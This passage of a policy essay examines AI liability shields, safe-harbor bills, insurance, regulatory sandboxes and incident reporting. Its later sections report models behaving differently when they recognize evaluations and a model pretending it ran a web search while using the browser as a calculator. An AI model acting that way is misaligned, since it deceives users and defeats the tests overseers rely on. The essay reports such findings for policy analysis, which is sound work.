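### The lawsuits developers face now

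Most claims rest on negligence or product liability, which are mainly matters of state law. In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Under a well-known test from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, skipping a precaution is negligent if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L* (*B* < *P* × *L*).

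Product liability depends on the product rather than its maker's conduct, so a claimant can argue that the design was defective or the warnings inadequate. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, says in a model state bill that courts have applied this law inconsistently to software and AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product and let a case over a teenager's suicide go ahead. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

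The law is least clear about bystanders, such as a company whose network someone else's AI agent breaks into. Unlike a customer, the company has not agreed to terms that might limit its claim. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents establish who pays in such a case or how careful a developer has to be. The user who instructed the agent may share the blame.

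The Trump administration has nonetheless made liability a large part of its safety policy. According to Eastland, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. If they are right, a shield from lawsuits would remove the protection that is supposed to make new rules unnecessary.

### How a shield changes the calculation

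Suppose a developer sells software that suggests drug doses to doctors. Its errors seriously injure ten patients a year, at a loss of $1 million each. An automatic check would prevent six injuries and cost $2 million a year. A court would find the developer negligent for skipping the check, because $2 million is less than the $6 million in harm it would prevent. But half of the six victims never sue or cannot prove what went wrong, so the developer expects to pay only $3 million if it skips the check. If it adds the check, it owes nothing for the other four injuries because it has taken reasonable care.

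| Legal position | Yearly cost with the check | Yearly cost without it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | $2 million | $3 million | Add the check |
| Immunity without conditions | $2 million | Nothing | Skip it |
| Immunity for publishing documents, which costs $200,000 | $2.2 million | $200,000 | Skip it |
| Immunity for adding the check | $2 million | $3 million | Add the check |

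Under the last shield, the developer makes the same choice as under ordinary law, with less risk that a jury gets the case wrong. The shield does worse than ordinary law a year later, when engineers invent a second check that costs $1 million and would prevent three of the remaining four injuries. Under ordinary law, the developer would add the second check because it would expect to save $1.5 million in damages. Under the shield, it has no legal reason to add the second check because the first already gives it immunity.

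Supporters of shields worry instead that the threat of lawsuits will drive useful software off the market. Suppose the software earns $4 million a year after the cost of the check, but the developer's lawyers expect $5 million in legal fees and in damages for doctors' errors, so the developer withdraws it. If the same doctors would injure 25 patients a year without the software, the threat of lawsuits has caused 21 extra injuries a year. A shield would prevent those injuries, provided that it still left the developer a reason to install the check.

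### The RISE Act

In June 2025 Cynthia Lummis, a US senator from Wyoming, introduced the RISE Act, whose full title is the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*. The bill would make a developer immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes it as the first stand-alone bill to offer developers a liability shield in return for disclosure.

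To qualify, a developer would have to publish two documents before release and keep them up to date. The model card covers the training data, test methods, performance and limitations. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including those hidden from users and the guidance given to people who rate its answers. The developer could black out trade secrets only if they had nothing to do with safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to tell professionals plainly how the product is known to fail.

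These are serious disclosure duties, but the bill sets no minimum level of safety, so it corresponds to the third row of the table above. A developer could disclose that its software gets one dose in 200 wrong and keep its immunity, unless a court found that releasing such a product was reckless. The definition of "error" includes output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm", which is the kind of mistake negligence law is meant to prevent.

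The rule on updates has a similar gap. A developer that discovers a serious new fault has 30 days to revise its documents, but it does not have to fix the fault. It keeps its immunity during those 30 days unless it acts recklessly.

Lummis responds that professionals would remain responsible. They would still have a duty to verify the software's output and stand behind their advice, according to the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025). An injured client could sue the professional, who usually has malpractice insurance and a professional license that can be revoked.

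Small airplanes provide some evidence that shielding manufacturers from lawsuits can work. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against the makers of small aircraft more than 18 years old. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok later estimated that the probability of an accident fell by about 14% once a plane's maker was shielded from liability. Owners flew less at night, filed more flight plans and retired old planes sooner, apparently because they could no longer count on suing the manufacturer.

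The comparison supports the idea that users take more care when they bear more of the cost, but it doesn't consider how liability affects the developer's precautions. A manufacturer can do little about a plane it sold 18 years ago, so freeing it from liability removes few precautions, whereas an AI developer can change its product every week. Congress also protected aircraft makers only after a plane had been in use for almost two decades, while the RISE Act would protect an AI product from its first day.

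The RISE Act would probably not cover Doctronic's unsupervised prescription renewals, since it requires a professional who exercises independent judgment. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in the Senate Commerce Committee, where it went on the day Lummis introduced it. Like the SANDBOX Act, it will expire when this Congress ends unless it passes.

### Private certification and recognized frameworks

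California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have had the state's attorney general license private organizations to certify the safety of AI models. Under the original text, a developer sued over personal injury or property damage could have cited the model's certification as a defense. The bill did not pass in 2025, and its two-year session has since ended.

Private certifiers can hire specialists faster than a government can and revise their standards without a new law, but developers choose and pay them. The same problem came up in October 2026 over a draft federal bill from Anthropic, an AI developer, that would let safety evaluators certify themselves. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available".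 SB 813 was better in this respect because it would have let the attorney general withdraw a certifier's license.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that how auditors are paid affects what they report. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo and three other economists randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution. A certification law could copy this arrangement, but auditors would still need a standard to check against, as the pollution limit was in Gujarat.

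Texas uses an existing framework instead of a certifier. Its AI law protects a company that discovers its own violation through testing or feedback. It also protects a company that discovers a violation through an internal review, if the company substantially follows a recognized framework. The law names a framework for generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The defense is already in force, but it applies only when the attorney general sues under that law, which mostly bans intentional misuse. It doesn't apply in an ordinary negligence suit over an injury.

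Since 2018, Ohio has gone further in computer security by giving companies that reasonably follow a recognized security framework a defense against some lawsuits over data breaches. The specialists who wrote those frameworks had years of recorded attacks to learn from. Under NIST's AI framework, a company is supposed to identify, measure and manage its risks, but it decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

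### An Illinois bill on mass harm

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would shield developers of large AI models from liability for "critical harms". State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February 2026. It covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing or exceed a set amount of training computation. A critical harm is at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

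A developer would lose this protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, it would also need to publish a safety protocol and follow it before release, and publish a report on the model's risks. The protocol must explain how the developer tests for danger and what it *may* do if a model crosses a danger threshold, but the bill does not specify that threshold. A developer could stop following the protocol after release without losing its immunity.

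Under SB 3444's 100-victim threshold, if a developer's carelessness helped someone poison 99 people, all of them could sue, but none could if there were 100 victims. When Congress limited the nuclear industry's payments, it also created a fund for victims. SB 3444 includes no fund and requires no insurance, though lawmakers might defend a limit on huge claims as a way to keep a useful company alive.

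Complying might not require much new work either, because a developer would count as complying if it followed another state's "substantially similar" framework, and California already requires large developers to publish one.

SB 3444 will expire when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027, unless Illinois enacts it first. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the state passed a separate safety bill in 2026 for frontier models, the most capable AI models.

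### Section 230

Supporters and critics of AI immunity both cite Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. Congress passed it when about one in seven American adults was online. The year before, a New York court had ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post because it moderated its message boards. A rival that did not moderate had escaped liability, so trying to remove harmful material increased a service's legal risk.

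Section 230 fixed this by establishing that a service is not the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. It had no end date and required nothing from services in return.

Courts soon read the protection broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user had posted advertisements for offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number as the contact. Zeran received death threats and argued that AOL had been slow to act after he complained. Traditionally, a bookstore, unlike a publisher, is liable for a defamatory book only if it knows or should know what is in it. Congress had mentioned only publishers, so Zeran argued that AOL, like a bookstore, could still be liable once it had notice. The appeals court held that AOL was protected even after notice, and other courts followed it.

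Section 230 has proved difficult to revise. Lawmakers have proposed dozens of changes, but the main one to pass, in 2018, removed protection for some claims about sex trafficking. Craigslist closed its personal ads within days, including the lawful ones. Three years later, the GAO found that federal prosecutors had used the criminal offense created by the 2018 law only once. In 2023, the Supreme Court decided a case about the scope of Section 230 immunity without resolving that question. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (Stone, 2026) describes a nearly 300-page draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn that covers both Section 230 and AI liability.

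The effects of the immunity are harder to establish than either side suggests. American online platforms grew to dominate much of the world, but they also had a large home market and plenty of venture capital. Starting in 2000, Europe also protected online hosts if they removed illegal material once they knew about it, but its platforms grew less, for many possible reasons. Craigslist's reaction is better evidence for the supporters, because the service dropped lawful activity when its legal risk rose. It doesn't help much in estimating how many people the immunity left without a remedy, which nobody has counted.

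The law professor David Ardia examined 184 decisions from Section 230's first 13 years and found that more than a third of the claims survived a defense based on the law. When the defense succeeded, courts took almost a year on average to decide. So even a simple immunity did not spare companies the cost of litigation. The RISE Act would give lawyers much more to argue about, such as whether a model card was rigorous enough and whether the professional had exercised independent judgment.

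Section 230 probably doesn't protect most AI output, because the model generates the words itself. Its original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have taken this view.

The *Zeran* decision is the most useful part of this history for AI. Congress wrote one sentence with bulletin boards in mind, a court extended its protection to services that knew about the harm, and Congress has left that reading in place for almost 30 years. A sunset clause would have forced lawmakers to reconsider it.

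### Insurance and a federal backstop

Liability is a weak deterrent against the largest harms even without a shield. If a developer with $10 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only $100 million because it can lose at most its assets. The law professor Gabriel Weil has therefore proposed compulsory insurance. He would also let juries award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, while the company can still pay.

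An insurer loses money if a developer it covers is careless, and it can refuse coverage. Compulsory insurance has elements of the three kinds of liability system distinguished in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025): those that assign blame, those that rely on markets, and those that pay victims quickly. The paper argues that the main task is to combine them.

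Insurers have too short a record to price catastrophe cover for AI developers, the same obstacle that nuclear insurers met in 1957. If five leading developers have each operated for three years without causing a catastrophe, their combined record is 15 developer-years. By the calculation behind the rule of three, that record still cannot exclude a yearly risk of about 18% per developer, so the fair yearly price of $1 billion in cover could be anything from almost nothing to $180 million. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. These requests are a weaker warning than the one in 1957, because an insurer may exclude a risk from a general policy in order to sell separate cover for it.

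Cristian Trout, who researches AI insurance, drew directly on nuclear law in two 2024 papers. In the first, he proposed that frontier developers be strictly liable for catastrophes, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. The developer alone would be liable, up to a fixed limit, and would have to insure against that liability.

The second paper proposes that the government cover losses too large for private insurers and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. To set the fee, the government would survey experts, including the developers' own staff, and pay them more for answers that prove more common than the respondents collectively predicted. In theory this rewards honesty, because people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than others do, and so can expect the group's average prediction for it to be too low. A risk-based fee would also correct a flaw in the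 nuclear pool, where careful and careless owners pay the same. But the fee would be based on opinions about a risk that nobody has measured, and some of those opinions would come from employees of the developers that pay it.

A shared fund on the nuclear model would work differently with so few companies. If six developers had to contribute $15 billion in equal shares after an accident, each would owe $2.5 billion, or about 17% of the total, compared with roughly 1% for the owner of a single nuclear reactor. The developers would therefore have a much stronger reason than reactor owners to inspect one another. They might also use similar methods, so one accident could reveal that all of them had the same problem.

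### Liability for what a model does on its own

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would make AI developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, rather than shield them from lawsuits, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The sponsors released the text on December 2, 2026, and Maloy is its only Republican backer. Because it is still a draft, they can take it to the new Congress in January without losing any legislative progress.

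If an AI agent broke into a port's control systems without being told to and destroyed $2 billion of equipment, the developer would pay under the SAFE AI Act's rule. Under Illinois's SB 3444, the developer would owe nothing if it had published the required documents and had not been reckless. The RISE Act would apply only if a professional was using the agent to serve a client.

The argument for the SAFE rule is that the port did not choose the agent, cannot inspect it and gains nothing from it, while the developer can at least test it. A developer that has to pay for harm whether or not it was careless also has a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of yet, like the second check in the dosing example. This is an advantage over both negligence law and a safe harbor.

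The business using the agent also affects the risk, because it decides which systems the agent can reach and how closely people watch it. If the developer pays all the damages, that business may take less care, as aircraft owners apparently did while they could still sue the manufacturer. A court could divide the damages between the developer and the business. A rule about unintended actions may also not cover deliberate misuse, such as when a user asks for help with a weapon and gets it.

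Several other proposals would make suing easier:

- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let individuals sue over AI products and make contract terms that waive their rights unenforceable. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* adds that they would have four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause.
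- A second model state bill from the Future of Life Institute would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm. A developer that released a model for anyone to download would remain responsible for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

A June 2026 draft would have overridden state laws on frontier models for three years but still left product liability to the states, as American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes.

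The European Union has updated its product liability law to cover software, and member states have until December 9, 2026, to implement the change. *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* doubts that this will help most victims, because they still have to prove that the software caused their injury. However, the new law lets courts presume a causal link in some technically complex cases. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, and Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for one.

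### Whether a standard can come before the evidence

If following a standard does not prevent harm, a safe harbor based on that standard protects companies merely for doing paperwork. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards, while AI has no agreed safeguards for each level of danger.

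In negligence cases, courts normally treat compliance with an industry standard as evidence of care, but they can still decide that the standard was too low. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm they would have avoided with working radios. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the court still held the owner responsible because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. A safe harbor based on industry practice would take that power away from courts at a stage when AI developers as a whole may well be slow to adopt useful precautions.

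In American law, a medical device maker's protection from lawsuits depends partly on the evidence the FDA has reviewed. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal approval blocks many state lawsuits over a high-risk device if the FDA has reviewed evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. In 1996 it had refused similar protection to a device that the FDA had cleared only because it resembled one already on the market. SB 3444 would protect AI developers in a similar situation, because a new model would need no protocol or report of its own if the developer foresaw no material difference from a model it had already evaluated.

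A narrow safe harbor based on a standard could be reasonable now where engineers understand how the harm happens and can test the remedy. For example, software that suggests drug doses can check each dose against a known maximum, and anyone can verify that the check works. A legislature could protect developers for two or three years from claims about overdoses that the check is designed to catch, and leave all other claims alone. No comparable test shows that a published protocol will stop an AI agent from attacking a port.

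For less settled practices, a legislature could have courts presume that a developer who complied with the standard took reasonable care. The injured person could rebut that presumption by showing that the developer knew of a danger the standard did not address. This would give careful companies some certainty while still allowing the standard to change.

Lawsuits can also discourage developers from looking for dangers, because a memo that describes a risk may become the best evidence against the company that wrote it. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that liability alone is partly "perverse" for this reason, since society depends on developers to discover what their models can do. He wants government or independent experts to ensure that developers investigate. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more optimistic and argues that good documentation lowers a responsible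 company's legal exposure, citing cases in nuclear power, aviation, health care and cybersecurity.

A legislature could instead keep certain safety reports out of AI lawsuits if the developer sends them to a regulator promptly, while leaving the developer liable for the harm. Federal law already keeps the NTSB's conclusions about an accident out of damages suits, so that investigators can concentrate on the cause. Excluding developers' reports would make it harder for victims to prove their cases, because a developer's own test results are often the only evidence of what it knew.

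## What the cases share, and how far AI resembles them

Most of the AI proposals would reuse forms of relief that governments have already tried. The table compares eleven grants of relief, including Utah's agreement with Doctronic. "Company, if sued" means that ordinary lawsuits remained available.

| Case | Relief | Evidence at the time | Who bears losses | Limit on scale | Reporting | Ending condition | Result so far |
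|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear liability, 1957 | No payment above $560 million per accident | Damage estimate, no accident rate | Insurers, taxpayers, then victims | None | Ordinary licensing duties | Ten-year sunset, for new reactors only | Five renewals, now to 2065 |
| Spaceflight, 2004 | FAA barred from most passenger-safety rules | Forecasts | Passengers, by consent | None | Safety record given to passengers | Fixed date, moved seven times | Far fewer flights than forecast |
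| Commercial drones, 2012 | No airworthiness certificate | FAA safety finding for each case | Company, if sued | Limits on height and place | Monthly, rarely analyzed | A general rule | Over 5,500 exemptions, then a rule |
| Hobby drones, 2012 | FAA barred from new rules | Decades of club flying | Hobbyist, if sued | None | None | None | Repeal in 2018 |
| Driverless cars, Arizona, 2015 | No permit or safety plan | None required | Company, if sued | None | None to the state | Governor could suspend testing | A death in 2018, later a large Waymo service |
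| Driverless cars, California, 2018 | Driverless use, by stages | Tests at earlier stages | Company, if sued | State can cut fleet or area | Crashes, and mileage in testing | Revocable permit | Cruise suspended, Waymo expanded |
| British financial sandbox, 2016 | Lighter licensing conditions | A test plan | Company, with agreed safeguards | Customer limit per test | Final report | End of the test | More investment, little published on harm |
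| Utah legal services, 2020 | Non-lawyers may own firms or give advice | Little American record | Company, if sued | No overall limit | Services and complaints | Two years, extended to seven | Under one complaint of harm per 1,000 services |
| NuScale reactor, 2023 | Exemptions from named design rules | Calculations, scale-model tests | As for other reactors | None | Ordinary licensing duties | None tied to results | Certified, not built |
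| Federal test reactors, 2025 | No NRC license, looser safety orders | Company analysis | As for other reactors | Test reactors only | Reduced record-keeping | None | Four started by the deadline |
| Doctronic, 2025 | AI may renew prescriptions | 500 urgent-care visits | Company, if sued | Doctors approve the first 250 per drug group | Monthly | 12 months, revocable | Small supervised sample |

### How the predictions held up

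Supporters of early regulatory relief predict that it will increase use of a technology. Commercial drones and driverless cars spread, as did nuclear plants for about two decades. Space tourism barely grew, no American small reactor sells power, and Arizona's financial sandbox had one participant left in 2025. Cost, demand and unfinished engineering explain most of these disappointments better than regulation does. Relief seems to matter most when a rule is the main obstacle to a product that already works, such as a camera drone.

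Relief produced a usable record less often. The FAA collected monthly reports from drone operators but left them mostly unread, and the British sandbox published little about customers' losses. California did better, as did Utah's legal-services program, because both required companies to report harm and some measure of use.

Press coverage is a poor replacement for such reports. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from news stories, with the collision reports that California requires within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database listed at most four incidents in a month, while the state received as many as 22 reports in a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, rising to 0.20 after allowing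 for late press coverage. In 54% of months the database listed no incidents, although companies were reporting collisions to the state.

Abraham and colleagues also used the mileage that California collects from companies testing the cars, which they needed to calculate incidents per million miles. From late 2020 to late 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed flat while the rate per million miles fell, though the fall was not statistically significant.

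Critics predict that temporary relief will become permanent. Congress has extended the nuclear cap and the spaceflight moratorium every time they were due to expire, and several of the spaceflight extensions changed only the expiration date. But the ban on rules for hobby drones, which had no end date, lasted less than seven years. British sandbox tests usually ended, because a firm had to qualify for a full license to continue.

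Whether relief increased harm is mostly unknown. Finding out requires a count of harms, a measure of exposure and a baseline, and among these cases only Waymo's cars have enough data on all three to support a conclusion. They injure people less often than human drivers do. But Waymo could be sued throughout, so its record doesn't show whether a liability cap makes companies careless. The nuclear liability cap would be a better test, but every American commercial reactor has operated under it, which leaves no uncapped American reactors for comparison.

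The critics have a stronger case on who bears the losses. The cap on nuclear liability explicitly moved the largest losses to victims, and the spaceflight law left passengers to accept risks that even the companies might not have identified. In most of the other cases the company remained liable, at least in law.

### Sunsets and experiments in practice

The American extensions may give too gloomy a picture of temporary laws. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) reports in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* that temporary laws grew from about 3% of new laws in Israel's first parliament to 15% in its nineteenth. Most of those he studied had expired. But he found little connection between making a law temporary and learning from it; legislators can let a law lapse without checking whether it worked.

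In *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020) ran experiments on why extensions are easy to get. They asked Israelis whether security services should be allowed to use physical force in terrorism interrogations. People were more willing to approve the policy for a limited time when it was offered as a compromise. In an experiment with 1,206 people, respondents were also more willing to extend the policy if they had read that it was already in force, although they learned nothing about whether it had worked. Critics of early relief warn about this kind of renewal. The experiments surveyed the general public about counterterrorism, so legislators renewing an industry exemption might behave differently.

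Legislators also hear from the industry. A review of international experience by Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, found that expiry and review clauses had done little to reduce regulation, because the groups that had supported a policy organized to keep it. The clauses were meant to make a rule's supporters justify it again. An exemption's defenders are the companies that use it, and they will have grown since the legislature first acted.

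Governments have often run these experiments carelessly. In 2019 the French Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, found that authorities had sometimes applied a measure to everyone before its trial was over, or used a trial to support a decision they had already made. In 2012 the Netherlands let dentists across the whole country set their own prices as an experiment, which left no comparison group. Political pressure ended the experiment early. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) also notes a "dearth" of empirical work on whether sandboxes are effective.

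A lottery would make the effect of relief easier to measure. If 40 firms qualified for a sandbox and the regulator admitted 20 at random this year and the rest next year, differences in funding between the two groups could not come from the regulator's skill at choosing promising firms. Measuring harm to customers would take a much larger sample. If a financial product normally harms 1% of its customers and relief raises that to 2%, a study would need about 2,300 customers of firms with relief and 2,300 of firms without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if customers of the same firm tend to have similar results.

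### Which terms worked better

The most informative comparisons are between cases that differ mainly in their terms. The FAA could set conditions on commercial drones and soon had a general rule for them, but it could not even require hobbyists to register the same drones until Congress changed the law.

California and Arizona dealt with some of the same driverless-car companies. California's permits probably do not explain Waymo's good driving, because its crash rate is far below the human rate even in Phoenix, where the state at first required much less. The permits did give California a way to stop bad driving, as on the freeways.

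The small-reactor cases suggest that regulatory relief should specify the rule it covers and rest on a reason that a test could disprove. NuScale's relief for backup power met this standard, and the Energy Department's did not. It is too early to compare the two approaches on safety, because NuScale has built no reactors and the test reactors have run only briefly.

The evidence on limits to scale is also thin. No case shows how large a trial should be, though the minimum size needed to detect a rare harm can be calculated. Doctronic's stepwise reduction in human review is still untested, because the company has not yet reached the later steps.

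These conclusions rest on only eleven well-known cases, which were not chosen at random. Even if seven of ten randomly chosen exemptions had turned out badly, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of bad outcomes would run from about 35% to 93%. Waivers that caused no trouble may have left no audit or lawsuit behind, and technologies that failed because a regulator refused relief may have left no record at all. Several of the eleven cases also share a regulator or a law, so they aren't independent.

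### What is different about AI

With earlier technologies, governments usually lacked a record because few people had used the product. Chatbots have more than a billion users, but there is no reliable count of the harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a rising number of reported incidents can reflect more harm per use, more use, or more reporting. If harms and reports of them both double while use triples, harm per use has fallen by a third.

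Their own example shows how unstable the counts are. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. For 2024 they found two. For 2025 they found 12 matching entries, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms. Six of those entries were individual cases and three were safety tests. The large totals evidently come mainly from entries that summarize many conversations, such as one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. A company that publishes such a figure can appear far more dangerous than one that doesn't.

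Autonomous agents, which act as well as answer, have a much shorter record. A chatbot's history is weak evidence about an agent that can send payments or change files. Unreleased models have no public record, though their developers may already use them internally. By default, large developers must every three months send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the agency's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These assessments are useful, but they don't count the failures that have occurred.

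Developers also replace models every few months, and OpenAI has measured how much of the old record still holds. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT, including sexual content and deceiving users about the use of tools. When GPT-5.4 replaced the previous model, the rates of nine kinds changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and the other 11 changed by more. So an old record is a reasonable guide to some harms, a poor guide to others, and no guide to new kinds. GPT-5.1, for example, introduced a new kind of misbehavior in which it used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

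AI also differs from the other cases in that one fault can appear in many places at once. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that a few models now underlie products in health care, finance and education, so a flaw in one model can spread to every product built on it. Driverless cars that share software have the same problem on a much smaller scale.

Shared faults weaken the rule of three, which assumes that trials are independent. A standard correction shrinks the sample. If *n* trials fall into groups of *m* similar ones, and results within a group have correlation *ρ*, the effective number of trials is roughly

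*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Suppose a model handles a million conversations without a serious failure, 10,000 in each of 100 kinds of situation, and *ρ* is 0.1. The effective number of trials is then about 1,000, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3 in a million to about 3 in 1,000.

Buying models from several developers may not reduce shared errors much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some questions may have been in the models' training data, which makes the result harder to interpret. But *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also cites findings that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. A hospital that uses one company's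 model to check another's may therefore catch fewer mistakes than it expects.

Relief is also harder to take back when anyone can download the model. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall such models after release. Abraham and colleagues contrast Uber, which stopped testing after the death in Tempe, with deepfake software, which thousands of people had copied before any regulator took an interest. By their estimate, the rate of deepfake incidents rose in 2022 and stayed high for 43 months. This trend is uncertain because they had to estimate use of the software from its popularity on a code-sharing site.

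Finally, some of the worst harms would not show up in a small trial. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it, while a service with a billion conversations a day would have about 100 such failures a day. Deliberate misuse is even harder to sample. A few thousand cooperative volunteers are unlikely to include anyone who wants to build a weapon, so a clean trial record would be almost irrelevant to that risk.

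### Tests before release

If no record exists, a regulator has to rely on tests, as the NRC did with NuScale's reactor. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in AI, where pre-release test results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in real use. One reason is that a model, unlike a reactor valve, may recognize that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it detects an evaluation, or badly because it realizes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

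*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. A government that made regulatory relief conditional on passing such an evaluation would need to decide in advance what to do if the evaluator could not reach a verdict.

Recognizing a test doesn't always change behavior, though. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in compliance with requests between contexts, and a 2026 finding that models' remarks about being tested had limited effect on what they did. Both results are reassuring about the models studied, but a regulator would have to check each new model.

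Williams and colleagues made tests look much more like ordinary use by taking real ChatGPT conversations, removing the last reply, and having the new model write its own. When asked to tell tests from real use, a model labeled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. The rate for the simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

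Their method also produced forecasts that anyone with the later data could check. When the rate of a kind of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Its estimated rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst miss was on the calculator trick, which was predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies but appeared in 35.2. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, although they did better on most of the rates that changed substantially.

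Errors of that size might be acceptable for rude replies but not for drug doses. Still, a forecast with a known error is more useful than a test score with an unknown one. A government could require companies seeking regulatory relief to publish their predicted rates of harm before release and the measured rates a few months later. Companies whose predictions were repeatedly far off would lose some of that relief.

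Outsiders could do some of this work. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of older conversations. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the results were still informative. An outside auditor would need access to the new model before release, so the developer would have to cooperate or the law would have to require access.

Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files, websites and other programs. Williams and colleagues had a model imitate the responses of those tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, another model picked the simulated session as the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulating model had better information about the original files and tools. The result makes tests of coding agents more believable,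 but it covers work inside one company and doesn't solve the problem of rare disasters.

### Incident reports after release

Tests can only look for failures that a person or an automated search knows how to recognize. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) compares AI with drugs, which regulators keep monitoring after approval because trials miss long-term effects and effects in some groups of patients.

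Few governments require anything similar for AI. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had passed laws requiring reports of AI incidents, and New York's law takes effect in 2027. The two state laws apply to a handful of leading developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. The European law applies to more products, but the reports go to different authorities, and nobody has to combine or publish them.

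California requires developers to report a critical incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). From 2027, the state will publish anonymized totals each year. Those totals may reveal a general trend, but nobody outside the state government will be able to calculate a particular model's harm rate, which a decision about relief requires.

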